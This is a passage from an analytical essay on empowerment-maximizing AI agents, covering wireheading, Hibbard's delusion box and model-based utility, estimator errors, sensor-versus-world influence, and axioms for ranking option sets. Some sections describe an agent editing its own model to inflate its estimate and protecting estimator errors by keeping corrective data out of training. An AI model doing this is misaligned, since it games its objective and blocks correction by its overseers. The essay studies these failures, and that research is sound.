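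What it does depends on how it scores the two futures. Let M be its present model, sₐ the state that M predicts after action a, and Mₐ the model the agent would have after a. Here are two possible rules:

present-model agent: choose the a with the highest E(sₐ, M)

future-estimate agent: choose the a with the highest E(sₐ, Mₐ)

E(s, M) is the empowerment of state s calculated with model M. The values are:

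| Option | Real empowerment | Score by the present model | Estimate the agent would then hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the model | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Walk to the other room | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |

The present-model agent walks and the future-estimate agent edits its model. Both know when they choose that the edit would make their model false, so neither is mistaken about the buttons. This is a separation test of the kind described earlier, and it shows that one agent wants control and the other wants the estimate. After the edit, the future-estimate agent sincerely believes it has 3 bits. Someone who met it only then would see its false belief but couldn't tell that the agent had chosen it.

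Neither agent needs a reward signal, so an agent can wirehead without one. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, notes that agents without rewards have no exact counterpart to the rat that presses a bar to stimulate its own brain, and treats the delusion box as the natural extension of the idea. He also explains why he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts, using his model of the world, that the drug would make him stop valuing his health and his family, and he judges that future to be bad by what he cares about now. The present-model agent treats the edit the same way, since it scores the future belief with its present model, in which the belief is false.

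### Scoring states of a model

Hibbard's 2012 paper generalizes the idea. An agent with a model-based utility function infers a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then computes utility from the states of that model. The agents that chose to use the delusion box instead computed utility directly from their observations.

One of his examples is an agent that earns a point whenever its last action matches a true-or-false variable in its environment. The variable takes a new random value only every fourth step. The agent can watch it through a sensor, or override the sensor and see whatever it likes. If it watches, it can predict the variable on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, so it earns 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 points per step on average. If it overrides the sensor, it can only guess, and earns 0.5. The agent leaves the sensor alone because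 its points depend on the variable, which it can track only through the sensor.

Hibbard has reason to present this as a demonstration by example rather than a general proof. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) constructs a utility function that is defined over states of the world but still endorses self-delusion, because it gives the highest score to states in which a delusion fixes the agent's reward at 1. The paper reports Hibbard's reply that his own functions are different in spirit. A model-based utility function protects an agent from tampering only if it scores the right part of the model. The future-estimate agent, for example, may have a perfectly accurate model and score states of that model, but the part of the state it scores is its own later estimate.

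Hibbard expects designers to describe a target that the agent can find in its model once it has learned one, such as the health of a particular person. Empowerment is harder to specify this way because it is a property of the whole pattern of responses that a model predicts, and the designer has to say which model to calculate it from. If the agent always uses its present model, it gains nothing by tampering with that model, but it also gets no credit for anything it might learn. If it uses whatever model it will have later, it gets credit for learning, but equal credit for editing the model to raise the estimate.

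### The cue in the maze

The present-model agent, as defined so far, would have no reason to read the manual for a panel of unlabelled switches, because it would score the state after reading with the model it had before. Similarly, Salge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not design empowerment for exploration, and that an agent with high empowerment is already satisfied even if it knows little about its surroundings. This seems wrong for an agent that wants control, since people who want control of a machine read the manual.

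In the small maze of Wilson and colleagues, described earlier, the agent's subjective empowerment rises from 1 bit to 1.585 bits when a cue shows it which side the cheese is on. Suppose the cheese was on the right from the start. Then going left would have given a shock, going right would have given cheese, and the third action would have shown the cue. The agent had three distinct outcomes available all along, or log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, so visiting the cue changed what it could predict without changing what its actions would cause.

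Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs to the true probabilities, so the initial 1 bit involves no error, and subjective and objective empowerment coincide in their terms. In the 2008 terms the two differ, because the full state of the world includes where the cheese is. The rise also depends on what counts as an observation. A standard software version of the maze reports position, reward and context separately, giving 24 possible observations. Each action then leads to its own set of observations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has seen the cue. Wilson and colleagues designed a smaller version partly to avoid this.

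Whether the agent gained control at the cue depends on what control requires. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, discusses Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know that the combination is 448-961-5237. She can dial that number, and dialling it would open the safe, so in one sense she can open it, though in the more natural sense she can't. Schwarz calls the weaker sense effective ability and the stronger one transparent ability. On his first analysis, Maisy has the effective ability because some decision she could make would result in the safe being open. To have the transparent ability, she must also know which decision that is.

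The same distinction changes the number of bits. Suppose that Maisy senses only whether the safe is open. Calculated with the real combination, her empowerment is 1 bit, because she can produce two outcomes: one number opens the safe and all the others leave it shut. Calculated with her own beliefs, it is 0 bits, because each of the ten billion possible numbers has the same tiny chance of opening the safe, so the outcome gives no information about which number she dialled.

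Each sense has its uses. When people say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they don't mean that he can hit that exact time at will. But Schwarz argues that the transparent sense matters for what someone ought to do. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, nobody would say that Maisy was obliged to open it. Moore (1985) supports him from work on planning in artificial intelligence, arguing in *A Formal Theory Of Knowledge and Action* that an agent considering a plan must ask whether it has the information to carry it out, as well as whether the physical conditions are met.

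An empowerment maximizer that wanted effective control would have no reason to visit the cue, while one that wanted transparent control would gain 0.585 bits there. So an agent that goes out of its way to learn doesn't thereby show that it wants a high estimate. It may want to be able to use its options, which requires knowing what they do.

### What honest learning does to the estimate

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) claims that an agent that learns an accurate causal model of the world will necessarily increase its empowerment. This is too strong for effective control, which the cue left unchanged. For the estimate, something close to it is true on average. Salge and colleagues report the following result:

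context-free empowerment ≤ contextual empowerment ≤ full-state empowerment

Context-free empowerment is what an agent calculates when it knows nothing about the current state of the world. Contextual empowerment is the average of what it calculates after observing a clue, weighted by each clue's probability. Full-state empowerment is the same average for an agent that always knows the exact state. Klyubin and colleagues explain that contextual empowerment is never lower than context-free empowerment because an agent can always ignore a clue and do as well as it would without one. If it uses the clue, it can choose different action probabilities for each case and interpret its later readings better.

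A single piece of news can still lower the estimate. Suppose an agent has a switch that has an even chance of being connected to a lamp. If it is connected, pressing it turns the lamp on, and the agent has 1 bit of empowerment. If not, the lamp stays off either way, and the agent has 0 bits. Before the agent finds out, pressing the switch has a one-half chance of lighting the lamp and leaving it alone has none, so the channel from its action to the lamp has a capacity of log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.32 bits. If the agent then reads the wiring diagram, its estimate is equally likely to rise to 1 bit or fall to 0, so reading the diagram raises the expected estimate from 0.32 to 0.5 bits.

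The second inequality sets a ceiling on the estimate an agent can expect from evidence, so if it expects a higher one, something other than evidence must be responsible. The agent with eight buttons is certain that they have only two effects, so by its present beliefs its full-state empowerment in that room is 1 bit. It can't expect any honest observation to raise its estimate above 1 bit, but it knows that the edit would raise it to 3 bits.

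Some self-deception keeps the estimate below the ceiling. Suppose the agent in the maze could paint an arrow on the wall, pointing right, and then erase its memory of painting it. It would take the arrow for the cue and calculate 1.585 bits, as it would after seeing the real cue. We can tell the two cases apart only by how the arrow got there. The cheese's location determines where the real cue points, but the painted arrow would point right wherever the cheese was. By the agent's present model, then, seeing the painted arrow is no reason to expect cheese on the right.

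This suggests a way to give the present-model agent credit for learning:

score of a = Σₖ P(k | a, M) × E(sₐ, M updated on k)

Here k is a piece of evidence that the agent might receive after action a. The current model M predicts how likely each piece is and determines what the agent should conclude from it. The cue scores 1.585 bits because either arrow would justify a definite belief about the cheese. The painted arrow scores 1 bit because it would justify no new belief. The edit also scores 1 bit because it changes the model without supplying any evidence.

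Hibbard makes a similar distinction. He proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent won't choose to change its utility function, because it would judge the change by its current one. He argues that the agent can still improve its predictive model, but it can't assess a better model by looking forward with the one it has, and must learn it by looking back over its history. An agent that learns this way accepts a new model because it fits the past, regardless of how much empowerment the model predicts.

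You can't tell the two kinds of agent apart by their curiosity, because honest learning also raises the expected estimate. Both would visit the cue if that were the only option. If painting the arrow were quicker, the future-estimate agent would paint it, while the revised present-model agent would still walk to the cue. The revised agent can still make mistakes. If it is wrongly certain that eight buttons have eight effects, it expects 3 bits after testing them and gets 1. The theorem concerns what the agent should expect given its beliefs, so it doesn't prevent errors when those beliefs are badly wrong. Hibbard's example is a man who mistakes the pistol on his table for a hair dryer and shoots himself trying to dry his hair. Such failures are much simpler than wireheading and don't involve any desire for a false belief.

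An agent might also want control over the model itself. *What Is Worth Representing* (Dai, Gopnik and colleagues, 2026) defines "representational empowerment", in which the inputs to the channel are edits to the agent's own representations and the outputs are the resulting representations. Taken alone, this measure would favour an agent that could put itself into many different states of mind, accurate or not. To measure it in practice, the paper therefore compares models by which goals the agent achieves when it plans with each one and then acts in the real environment. The eight-button edit would gain nothing by this comparison, because no plan made with the edited model could produce more than two effects with the buttons.

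They also asked 70 people to work out the causal rules of an alchemy game, choosing at each step whether to observe coarsely, at a medium level or finely. Finer observations distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose medium 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and those who chose medium more often tended to reach more goals. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than the alternatives did. People apparently did not seek the model with the most distinctions. But the experimenters had told them they would have goals to reach, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that has none.

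### When the estimator is wrong

The planner in the button room calculates empowerment exactly from its model. Most recent systems train a network to estimate it, and these estimates can be wrong even without tampering.

Some environments are exceptions because they are small enough to need no estimator. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) used a grid world whose rules they knew, so they could calculate the empowerment of every state directly and use those values as the reward. Their agents could still fail to learn, but the reward had no errors for them to exploit.

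Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method was among the first to replace the exact calculation with a learned one, and it worked in simple settings. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), Ji and colleagues ran it as a baseline on harder tasks. It was unstable in two tasks with a simulated ant, and the ant hardly moved. A later method, LatentGCE, sometimes got the ant to a football, but then had it kick the ball into the corner of the arena, where the ant can do little with it. Ji and colleagues' own system usually did better, and the ant moved to the centre of an empty arena or stayed close to the ball. But when one version measured empowerment over all 42 of the ant's variables, including its joint angles, the network and the skills it evaluated settled on tiny movements, which gave a high estimate although the ant did nothing of interest.

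An agent that wants only control can still be drawn to places where its estimator is wrong. Suppose ten rooms all have a true empowerment of 2 bits, and the estimator is independently off by half a bit in each, with an even chance of being too high or too low. The chance that at least one room gets an estimate of 2.5 bits is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. An agent that picks the room with the highest estimate will therefore almost always pick one it overrates. Anyone who chooses among uncertain options faces the same problem, including a buyer who picks the house with the best survey. Many learned estimators are designed to underestimate on average, but if they underestimate some places more than others, the agent will still prefer the places they underestimate least.

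Sometimes a high estimate is correct. Ji, Levine and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) that in a world with continuous states, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still be almost useless for later tasks. If a robot arm can place its tip at any of 2²⁰ points, about a million, within a single millimetre, and its sensors can tell them apart, it has 20 bits of empowerment. That is ten times as much as an agent has in a room with four different buttons. But if a task's payoff changes smoothly with position, it will hardly vary across a millimetre. The ant's tiny movements may partly be this kind of real but trivial control. An agent that sought out such a state would be right about its empowerment, and the fault would lie in the designers' choice of what to measure.

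When the estimate is too high, the drift doesn't show whether the policy wants control or the estimate itself. An agent that wanted the estimate would go to the overrated place, but so would one that wanted control and trusted a faulty estimator. They would respond differently to a correction. An agent that wants control has a reason to test the estimator where its readings are unusually high, and to leave if the test goes badly, whereas one that wants the estimate has a reason to protect the error, for instance by keeping the data that would correct it out of the network's training. The failures that Ji and colleagues report involve nothing like this. Their policies have no evident representation of the estimator, so they couldn't have intended to preserve its mistakes.

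The theories of content discussed earlier disagree about such a policy. If a state gets its content from what its designers built it to do, the ant that kicks the ball into the corner has made a mistake about control, because the estimator was built to measure control. If the content comes from training, going to the corner is not a malfunction in the policy. Training strengthened the policy's habits because they raised the estimate, and it would have done so whether or not they gave the ant any control. But this only gives the policy the function of producing high estimates, which does not show that it wants them, just as a thermostat's function of producing a certain reading does not show that it prefers the reading to a warm room.

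## Does it want control over the world, or over its own sensors?

An agent may care about neither a reward signal nor a high estimate and still not want control over the world. Empowerment is defined over the channel from the agent's actions to its sensor readings. Even if the agent has a perfect model and doesn't distort the estimate, the result measures only how much the agent could vary what it senses, which can be far more or far less than how much it could change its surroundings.

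### Why the measure ends at the sensors

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv chose this endpoint on purpose. They drew on the psychologist James Gibson, who described an animal's environment through what the animal can perceive and do. In their 2008 paper, they count the information an agent puts into its surroundings only in terms of "what it can perceive itself", not what other agents or an all-knowing observer would detect.

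Measuring an agent's influence over its own sensors has practical advantages. A robot's wheels disturb the dust differently on every route, so a measure that counted every effect on the world would be enormous almost anywhere and wouldn't help the robot decide where to go. An agent can also estimate its influence over its sensors from its own history, without outside information. The other argument is evolutionary. Processing information takes energy, so Klyubin and colleagues expect organisms to lose senses that their actions can't affect, and actions whose effects they can't sense. An animal's sensors would then already cover much of what matters to it.

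They also tried to show that a measure computed only from the agent's own data can pick out things in the world. They laid a robot dog, a Sony AIBO, on a desk, where it tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds and then measured the distance to whatever was ahead. A book stood in front of it for some stretches of the 1,000 actions. A search program then looked for a two-state memory, updated only from the robot's actions and readings, that would raise its empowerment. When knowing about the book would have raised empowerment noticeably, the best memories usually raised it nearly as much, and their state matched the book's presence well. The program found the book because the book changed how the robot's movements affected its readings, and it would have missed anything that had no such effect.

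### The lamp panel

Suppose a robot with a camera can roam a room with 16 positions, each with a different view. It can reach all 16 within its horizon, so its empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. It can instead dock at a panel of ten lamps that fills the camera's view. Once docked, it can't move, but it can switch each lamp on or off. That gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, or 10 bits, so an empowerment maximizer docks at the panel and stays.

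The lamps are real, the camera shows them as they are, and the robot's objective empowerment is 10 bits, so the robot is not mistaken about the facts. The delusion box, by contrast, let an agent fake its observations. If the robot wants what the formula measures, it has succeeded.

Whether the robot failed when it gave up its freedom to move for some coloured lights depends on what determines the object of its desire. If the designers' purpose determines it, a robot that an engineer built with the formula to explore a building fails at the panel. Klyubin and colleagues wanted to measure influence that the agent can perceive, and a robot built for that purpose succeeds. If the robot's own representations determine the object, it is hard to find any failure, because moving around matters to the robot only as a way of getting different views.

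The panel gives the robot plenty of control over both the world and its sensors, so it doesn't separate them, but two variations do. In the first, the robot can dock at a desk that controls an identical panel in the next room, which it can never see. In the second, it can plug a cable into its own camera and directly set each of ten points in the image to light or dark.

| Where the robot docks | Influence on its surroundings | Influence on its readings |
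|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (it roams the room) | 4 bits | 4 bits |
| Panel in view | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| Panel in the next room | 10 bits | 0 bits |
| Camera cable | 0 bits | 10 bits |

A robot that follows the definition of empowerment will choose the cable over the hidden panel. It doesn't prefer to see any particular image, and it doesn't have to use the cable once it has it.

### Which parts of the world count?

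The obvious fix is to define the channel's output as the state of the world instead of the agent's sensor readings. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, call the two versions "state empowerment" and "observation empowerment". They treat state empowerment as an extra that researchers can report when they have access to the environment's full state, as in a simulator.

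The repair makes the hidden panel attractive to the robot and the cable worthless to it, provided the camera doesn't count as part of the world. The robot still values the visible panel, because each of the 1,024 lamp patterns is a different state of the world. To get the robot back into the room, someone has to decide that the lamps don't count, or count for less.

Someone also has to decide how finely to measure. Takahashi and Hayashi point out that for continuous quantities the value can depend on the resolution, and they want researchers to report the resolution they use. Suppose the room is four metres square and the 16 positions are one-metre squares. Measuring the robot's position to the nearest 12.5 centimetres instead gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 positions, or 10 bits, which ties with the panel. With 10-centimetre squares there are 1,600 positions, or 10.6 bits, and the robot leaves the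 lamps alone, although the room and the panel haven't changed.

Designers choose what an empowerment maximizer senses, though they don't always draw attention to the choice. The agent that balanced the pole sensed only the pole's angle, which the experimenters had divided into 101 equal bins. If they had chosen the cart's position instead, a fallen pole would presumably have reduced the agent's empowerment very little, because it could still push the cart either way.

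Some recent work makes the choice explicit. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, write the sensed outcome as

Y = C X

where X is a list of numbers describing the agent's future state and C is a matrix that picks out the parts the agent "seeks to control". If the list gives a bird's two position coordinates, its heading and its speed, then C = (0 0 1 0) keeps the heading and discards the rest.

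They used the heading in a simulated flock of 125 agents, each of which tends to turn the way its neighbours are going. With only that tendency, the flock soon moves in one direction, and average empowerment falls as each agent loses control over its own heading. When every agent also steers to raise its own empowerment, the flock splits into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stays much higher. An earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner gave its agents a similar aim, keeping as many different future views open as possible, but measured those views through a simple artificial retina. Those agents stayed together and moved in the same direction.

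Shah and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that the choice of sensor matters. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the sensor's effect. But it would be odd to say that agents in both flocks simply want control, since one kind wants control of its heading, which someone chose for it.

Wilson and colleagues ran into the same problem with the standard software version of the cheese-and-shock maze. With its 24 observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has seen the cue. They propose counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, which in this maze means the reward. Visiting the cue then raises empowerment from 1 bit to 1.585 bits, as it does in their smaller version. But an agent that only tries to raise its empowerment has no such preferences, so it can't select observations this way.

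### Aiming at the world

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, AI researcher Abram Demski discusses a more general version of the problem, which concerns environmental goals, meaning goals about the state of the world rather than the agent's sensory data. He imagines people training a system to build bridges by showing it examples. If the system learns to recognize bridge-building from camera images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Its trainers can add examples of this trick marked as wrong, but they can't foresee every trick.

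Demski then considers a system that first learns a model of the world purely by predicting well, and separately learns which states of that model count as bridge-building. It would reject the video because no bridge gets built. But the training labels always fit at least as well with the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means whatever people label as bridge-building in training. No further example can rule this out, because any label the trainers give it will agree with that hypothesis. He tentatively suggests asking people about imaginary cases, including worlds where nobody is labelling anything. The system would then have to explain its model in terms people understand, which is itself a hard problem.

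Engineers would face the same difficulty if they wanted to count only a robot's influence over useful things, such as doors and tools. They could mark the parts of the robot's model that count, but the marks would fit "influence over whatever the engineers marked" as well as "influence over useful things."

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by what their utility functions score. One kind, such as an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, scores states of the environment. Another scores its own observations, and would willingly build itself a perfect virtual reality. A third scores its internal states, such as feeling happy. A fourth, such as an imaginary robot that only wants to twitch, scores its own actions.

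An empowerment maximizer that plans with an accurate model is closer to the paperclip maximizer than to the virtual-reality builder, even when its channel ends at its sensors. An agent that scores observations would have a favourite pattern of lamps, but the robot at the panel scores 10 bits whichever pattern is showing. It scores its situation, in which the switches, lamps and camera are connected so that its actions could change its readings. As long as the laws of the world stay fixed, that is a fact about the state of the environment. If the robot has a desire, it is about a narrow and rather self-centred part of the world, much as a person's wish for a room with a view is about the room.

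The essay also argues that a robot's choice between the cable and the hidden panel couldn't prove what it cares about. It describes Alice, who cares about the world and refuses to enter a perfect simulation. Someone could insist that Alice cares only about her observations and happens to hate the observation of going into the simulation. Her behaviour can't refute that description, but it needs a special exception that the ordinary description doesn't. Similarly, a robot that chose the hidden panel would probably care about its surroundings, but we could confirm that only by examining how it computes its choices.

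### Influence and control

Even influence over the right part of the world may not amount to control. Joshua Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control* (2014), argues that an agent exercises control by making its behaviour match the content of an intention. He illustrates this with Frankie, a hopeless baseball player who shuts his eyes, swings hard and hits a home run. Frankie intended a home run and his swing caused one, so he had the causal power to produce it, but he lacked the ability to do it again if the ball had come in slightly higher or faster.

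Shepherd measures how much control an agent has by fixing an intention, varying the circumstances, and counting how often the agent succeeds when it tries. For example, Bill throws darts at a bullseye in 100 different circumstances. He hits it 11 times, comes within an inch 46 times, and comes within five inches 82 times, so his control is 0.11 for the bullseye and higher for the looser standards. *From causation to conscious control* (2023) argues that Shepherd's theory still doesn't separate control from mere causation.

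Empowerment captures part of Shepherd's idea. It falls when the results of actions are unreliable, so Frankie's wild swing would score badly. But the formula has no term for intention, and it adds up an agent's influence over everything its sensors register. Shepherd allows that something may correspond to an agent's total causal power, but he thinks talk of someone's total control refers to nothing precise. By his standard, the robot at the panel has a great deal of causal power over the lamps.

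A defender of empowerment could reply that Shepherd's success rate is hypothetical too. Bill has control over the dart even while asleep, because he would hit the bullseye 11% of the time if he tried. Perhaps the robot likewise has control over the lamps because it would succeed if it tried to light the third one. But it isn't clear what trying would be for the planner, since its program has nowhere to specify a target pattern. The only thing it could try and fail to do is reach a state of high empowerment, and it may have plenty of control over that.

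Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, turn "would succeed if they tried" into a number. They want AI systems to preserve people's power, and they object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. Their measure starts with a family of goals that a person might have, each of which is a set of states in which the goal counts as attained. For every goal g, they estimate C(g), the probability that the person would attain it if they pursued it, with later success counting for less. The person's power is then

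power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and they suggest 2, so that reliable options count for more. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. Someone with four goals and an even chance of attaining whichever one they pursue has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits.

This number is never lower than empowerment if every outcome counts as a goal, ζ is 1, and the person always picks the best action. For the two actions that each work 90% of the time, it is log₂(0.9 + 0.9) = 0.85 bits, while empowerment is 0.53 bits.

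We can test this measure with the lamps in the same way. If the goals are the room's 16 positions, and we ignore delays, the robot has 4 bits of power while it roams and none at the panel, where the only goal it can attain is the position it already occupies. If each pattern of lamps is also a goal, the panel gives it about 10 bits. Heitzig and Potham require all goals in the family to count equally, so we still have to decide which variables matter, now by choosing which goals to include.

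### Influence that serves no goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worked out how the two measures are related. They imagine a robot assisting a person who has one of N goals, all equally likely, and the robot doesn't know which. Between power and empowerment they place a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how many bits an observer would learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

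floor from goal attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions ≤ empowerment

The last two steps are fairly intuitive. A goal can affect events only through the person's actions, so events can't carry more information about the goal than about the actions. Empowerment is a maximum over possible ways of acting, including the person's actual one, so the information that events carry about the person's actions can't exceed it.

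Suppose there are two goals, and a person attains whichever one they pursue 90% of the time. Failure looks the same for both goals. An observer can guess the goal from which one the person attained and be right at least 90% of the time. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the remaining uncertainty of an observer this accurate to at most 0.47 bits, so the floor is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of revelation. The outcome actually reveals 0.9 bits, because the observer learns the whole answer nine times out of ten and nothing the rest of the time. The floor rises with Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, so if people can attain their goals, they must also have empowerment.

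Another example shows that the reverse doesn't hold. A person stands in a hub with four rooms leading off it and wants to enter one of them. There is also a board of seven switches. The robot can make either the switches or the doors respond, and the person has three steps.

- **The switches respond.** At each step the person can flip any of the seven or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, and empowerment is 9 bits. The doors don't open, so the person can't reach any room. Someone who keeps trying a door produces the same history whichever room they want, and revelation is zero.
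- **The doors respond.** The person can enter any of the four rooms at step one, two or three, or stay in the hub, which makes 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 histories. Empowerment is log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits. The person can reach any room for certain, and revelation is at its maximum of 2 bits.

A robot that maximized the person's empowerment would lock the doors and turn on the switches. It would do so even if only the final state counted, as in the original definition, because the switches would offer 64 outcomes (6 bits) and the doors five (2.32 bits). Limited sensors don't cause this choice, since everyone in the example can see the full state of the world. Adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit, although a person with four possible goals can never use more than 2 bits to pursue them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues think this is the usual situation, since people care whether a room is clean, not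 where each grain of dust lies.

Their other example keeps the amount of information the same and changes only which outcome each action leads to. It swaps the connections for the two goals that the person attains 90% of the time, so that pursuing either goal delivers what pursuing the other used to. An observer who knows about the swap can still work out the goal, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's success rate drops from 90% to zero. Siddharth Reddy and colleagues had similarly noticed in 2022 that randomly shuffling the keys of an interface doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry to the next state.

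The example depends on the person continuing to act as before, since they could learn the new connections and recover. It also matters whose goal it is. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that when an agent invents its own labels for its skills, relabelling them does no harm. The same is true of an empowerment maximizer acting for itself. If someone rewired a robot's panel so that the switch for the third lamp worked the seventh, and the robot updated its model to match, its empowerment would be unchanged. A person who wanted the third lamp on would at least be annoyed. This is a good reason to doubt that the robot wants control in Shepherd's sense, since its empowerment is the same whichever action produces which result.

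The researchers also examined how often the measures diverge in random environments. Each simulated state had eight actions and five possible outcomes, linked by random probabilities, and every outcome counted as a goal. In all 50,000 states, the quantities came in the order that the proof requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, of which 85% was revelation, and the floor averaged 0.274 bits.

They also compared which of the 50 states in each environment ranked first on each measure. The same state ranked first for empowerment and revelation 58% of the time, and for revelation and the floor 42% of the time. Picking at random would give 2%. Disagreements between empowerment and revelation were usually small. The state with the most revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment. The empowerment and revelation rankings agreed less as the numbers of actions and outcomes grew.

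So in worlds without much structure, seeking empowerment is a fair way to stay able to attain goals. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that their simulations favour agreement. Every outcome was a goal, so an agent had nothing like the board of switches to waste its influence on, and no connection was swapped. Adding something like the board or swapping a connection could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero.

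## Can an agent want open options without wanting anything they lead to?

The robot docked at the lamp panel can produce 1,024 patterns and has no preference among them. If it desires anything, it desires the options themselves and not what they lead to. Such a desire is goal-agnostic, meaning it is defined without reference to any particular outcome that the agent prefers.

Many people would find something wrong with a desire like this, but they may have different faults in mind. It might be inconsistent, so that no agent could follow it without contradicting itself. It might be unintelligible, so that nobody could understand why the agent wanted options. Or it might be pointless, because the agent would gather options and never use them. A desire can have one of these faults without the others. For example, John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks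 and on lawns. His desire is consistent and more or less intelligible, but most people would call it pointless.

### Ranking menus by size

Economists use the word "menu" for a set of options from which someone will later choose one. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, asked when one menu offers more freedom than another, leaving aside how good the options are. Write A ≽ B for "menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B", ~ for "the same freedom" and ≻ for "more freedom". They proposed three axioms:

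1. {x} ~ {y}. Someone who can only have tea is no freer than someone who can only have coffee.
2. {x, y} ≻ {x}, if x and y are different. Having some choice is better than having none.
3. A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {z} ≽ B ∪ {z}, for any z that is in neither menu. Adding the same new option to both menus, or removing it from both, doesn't change how they compare.

They also require the ranking to be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. They proved that only one ranking meets all these conditions:

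A ≽ B if and only if A has at least as many options as B

Menus of drinks show how the proof works. By the first axiom, {tea} ~ {juice}, and adding coffee to both gives {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, coffee}. Likewise, {coffee} ~ {milk}, and adding juice to both gives {juice, coffee} ~ {juice, milk}. So {tea, coffee} ~ {juice, milk}, although the two menus share no drinks. For menus of different sizes, adding milk to both sides of {tea, coffee} ≻ {tea} gives {tea, coffee, milk} ≻ {tea, milk}, so the menu of three ranks above the menu of two. The same steps work for menus of any size.

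In a deterministic world, an agent that can reach N distinguishable readings has an empowerment of log₂ N bits. The logarithm rises with N, so empowerment ranks states by how many readings the agent can reach, just as Pattanaik and Xu's theorem ranks menus by how many options they contain. In the maze, a blind alley is a menu of two cells and an open cell is a menu of five.

An empowerment maximizer's preferences aren't inconsistent in the usual sense, because an agent that ranks states by a number can't have circular preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk, and milk to tea does have circular preferences, so a trader could keep swapping drinks with that person forever and charge a small fee each time. No trader could exploit an empowerment maximizer this way.

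The match between the theorem and empowerment has limits. Foster's *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (2010) credits Walter Bossert with observing that Pattanaik and Xu assume there is no uncertainty, so people always get exactly the option they pick. When actions are unreliable, empowerment uses an effective number of options, which is about 1.4 for two actions that each work 90% of the time. If the agent gains another action that always produces a reading no other action produces, the effective number rises by exactly 1, by a standard result in information theory, to about 2.4, or 1.29 bits.

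Two consistent agents that rank menus of options in the same order can also differ in which gambles they accept. Suppose an agent can either have four options for certain or toss a coin that gives it one option or eight. Four options provide 2 bits of empowerment and the gamble provides 1.5 bits on average, so an agent that maximizes expected empowerment declines the gamble. The gamble provides 4.5 options on average, so an agent that maximizes the expected number of options accepts it.

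Foster also tested how much each axiom contributes. If an extra option never reduces freedom but may not increase it, the only possible rankings are counting the options and treating all menus as equal. If adding an option to both menus must preserve their order but removing one need not, rules that count options only up to a limit also become possible. An agent with such a rule might want at least five options and not care about having a sixth. Foster concludes that the result depends mostly on the axiom that all single-option menus are equal. That axiom formalizes having no goal, since anyone who wanted tea would reject it.

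### Unknown tastes

People who like to keep their options open usually have a reason. They don't know what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied someone who picks a menu now and one item from it later, like a diner who books a restaurant on Monday for Friday. He assumed that a menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains. He also assumed that if adding some dishes to a menu makes no difference, adding them still makes no difference after the menu has grown. A person whose ranking of menus meets these conditions ranks them as if by the formula

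value of A = Σₛ P(s) × (the highest u(x, s) for any x in A)

Here s is a taste the person might turn out to have, P(s) is its probability, and u(x, s) is how much the person would then like option x. The converse also holds, so a person likes flexibility in Kreps's sense exactly when they act as though their future tastes were uncertain.

Take two equally likely tastes. With one of them the person values a at 1 and everything else at 0, and with the other the person values b at 1 and everything else at 0. The menu {a} is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and so is {b}. The menu {a, b} is worth 1, because it suits the person either way. Now add an option c that neither taste favours:

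| Menu | Value on Kreps's formula | Number of options | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| {b} | 0.5 | 1 | 0 bits |
| {a, b} | 1 | 2 | 1 bit |
| {a, c} | 0.5 | 2 | 1 bit |
| {a, b, c} | 1 | 3 | 1.585 bits |

The person with uncertain tastes finds c worthless, so they value {a, c} no more than {a}. The agent that counts options values {a, c} as much as {a, b}, and values {a, b, c} most.

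With different tastes, though, Kreps's formula gives the same ranking as counting. Suppose there are three equally likely tastes, each valuing a different one of the three options and nothing else. Any menu is then worth a third of the number of its options. Foster reports a similar result for a proposal by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which can reduce to counting if every possible preference is equally likely. The equal probabilities are essential. If every taste is possible and the agent has no idea how likely each one is, Foster's own measure ranks one menu above another only when it contains everything in the other and something more.

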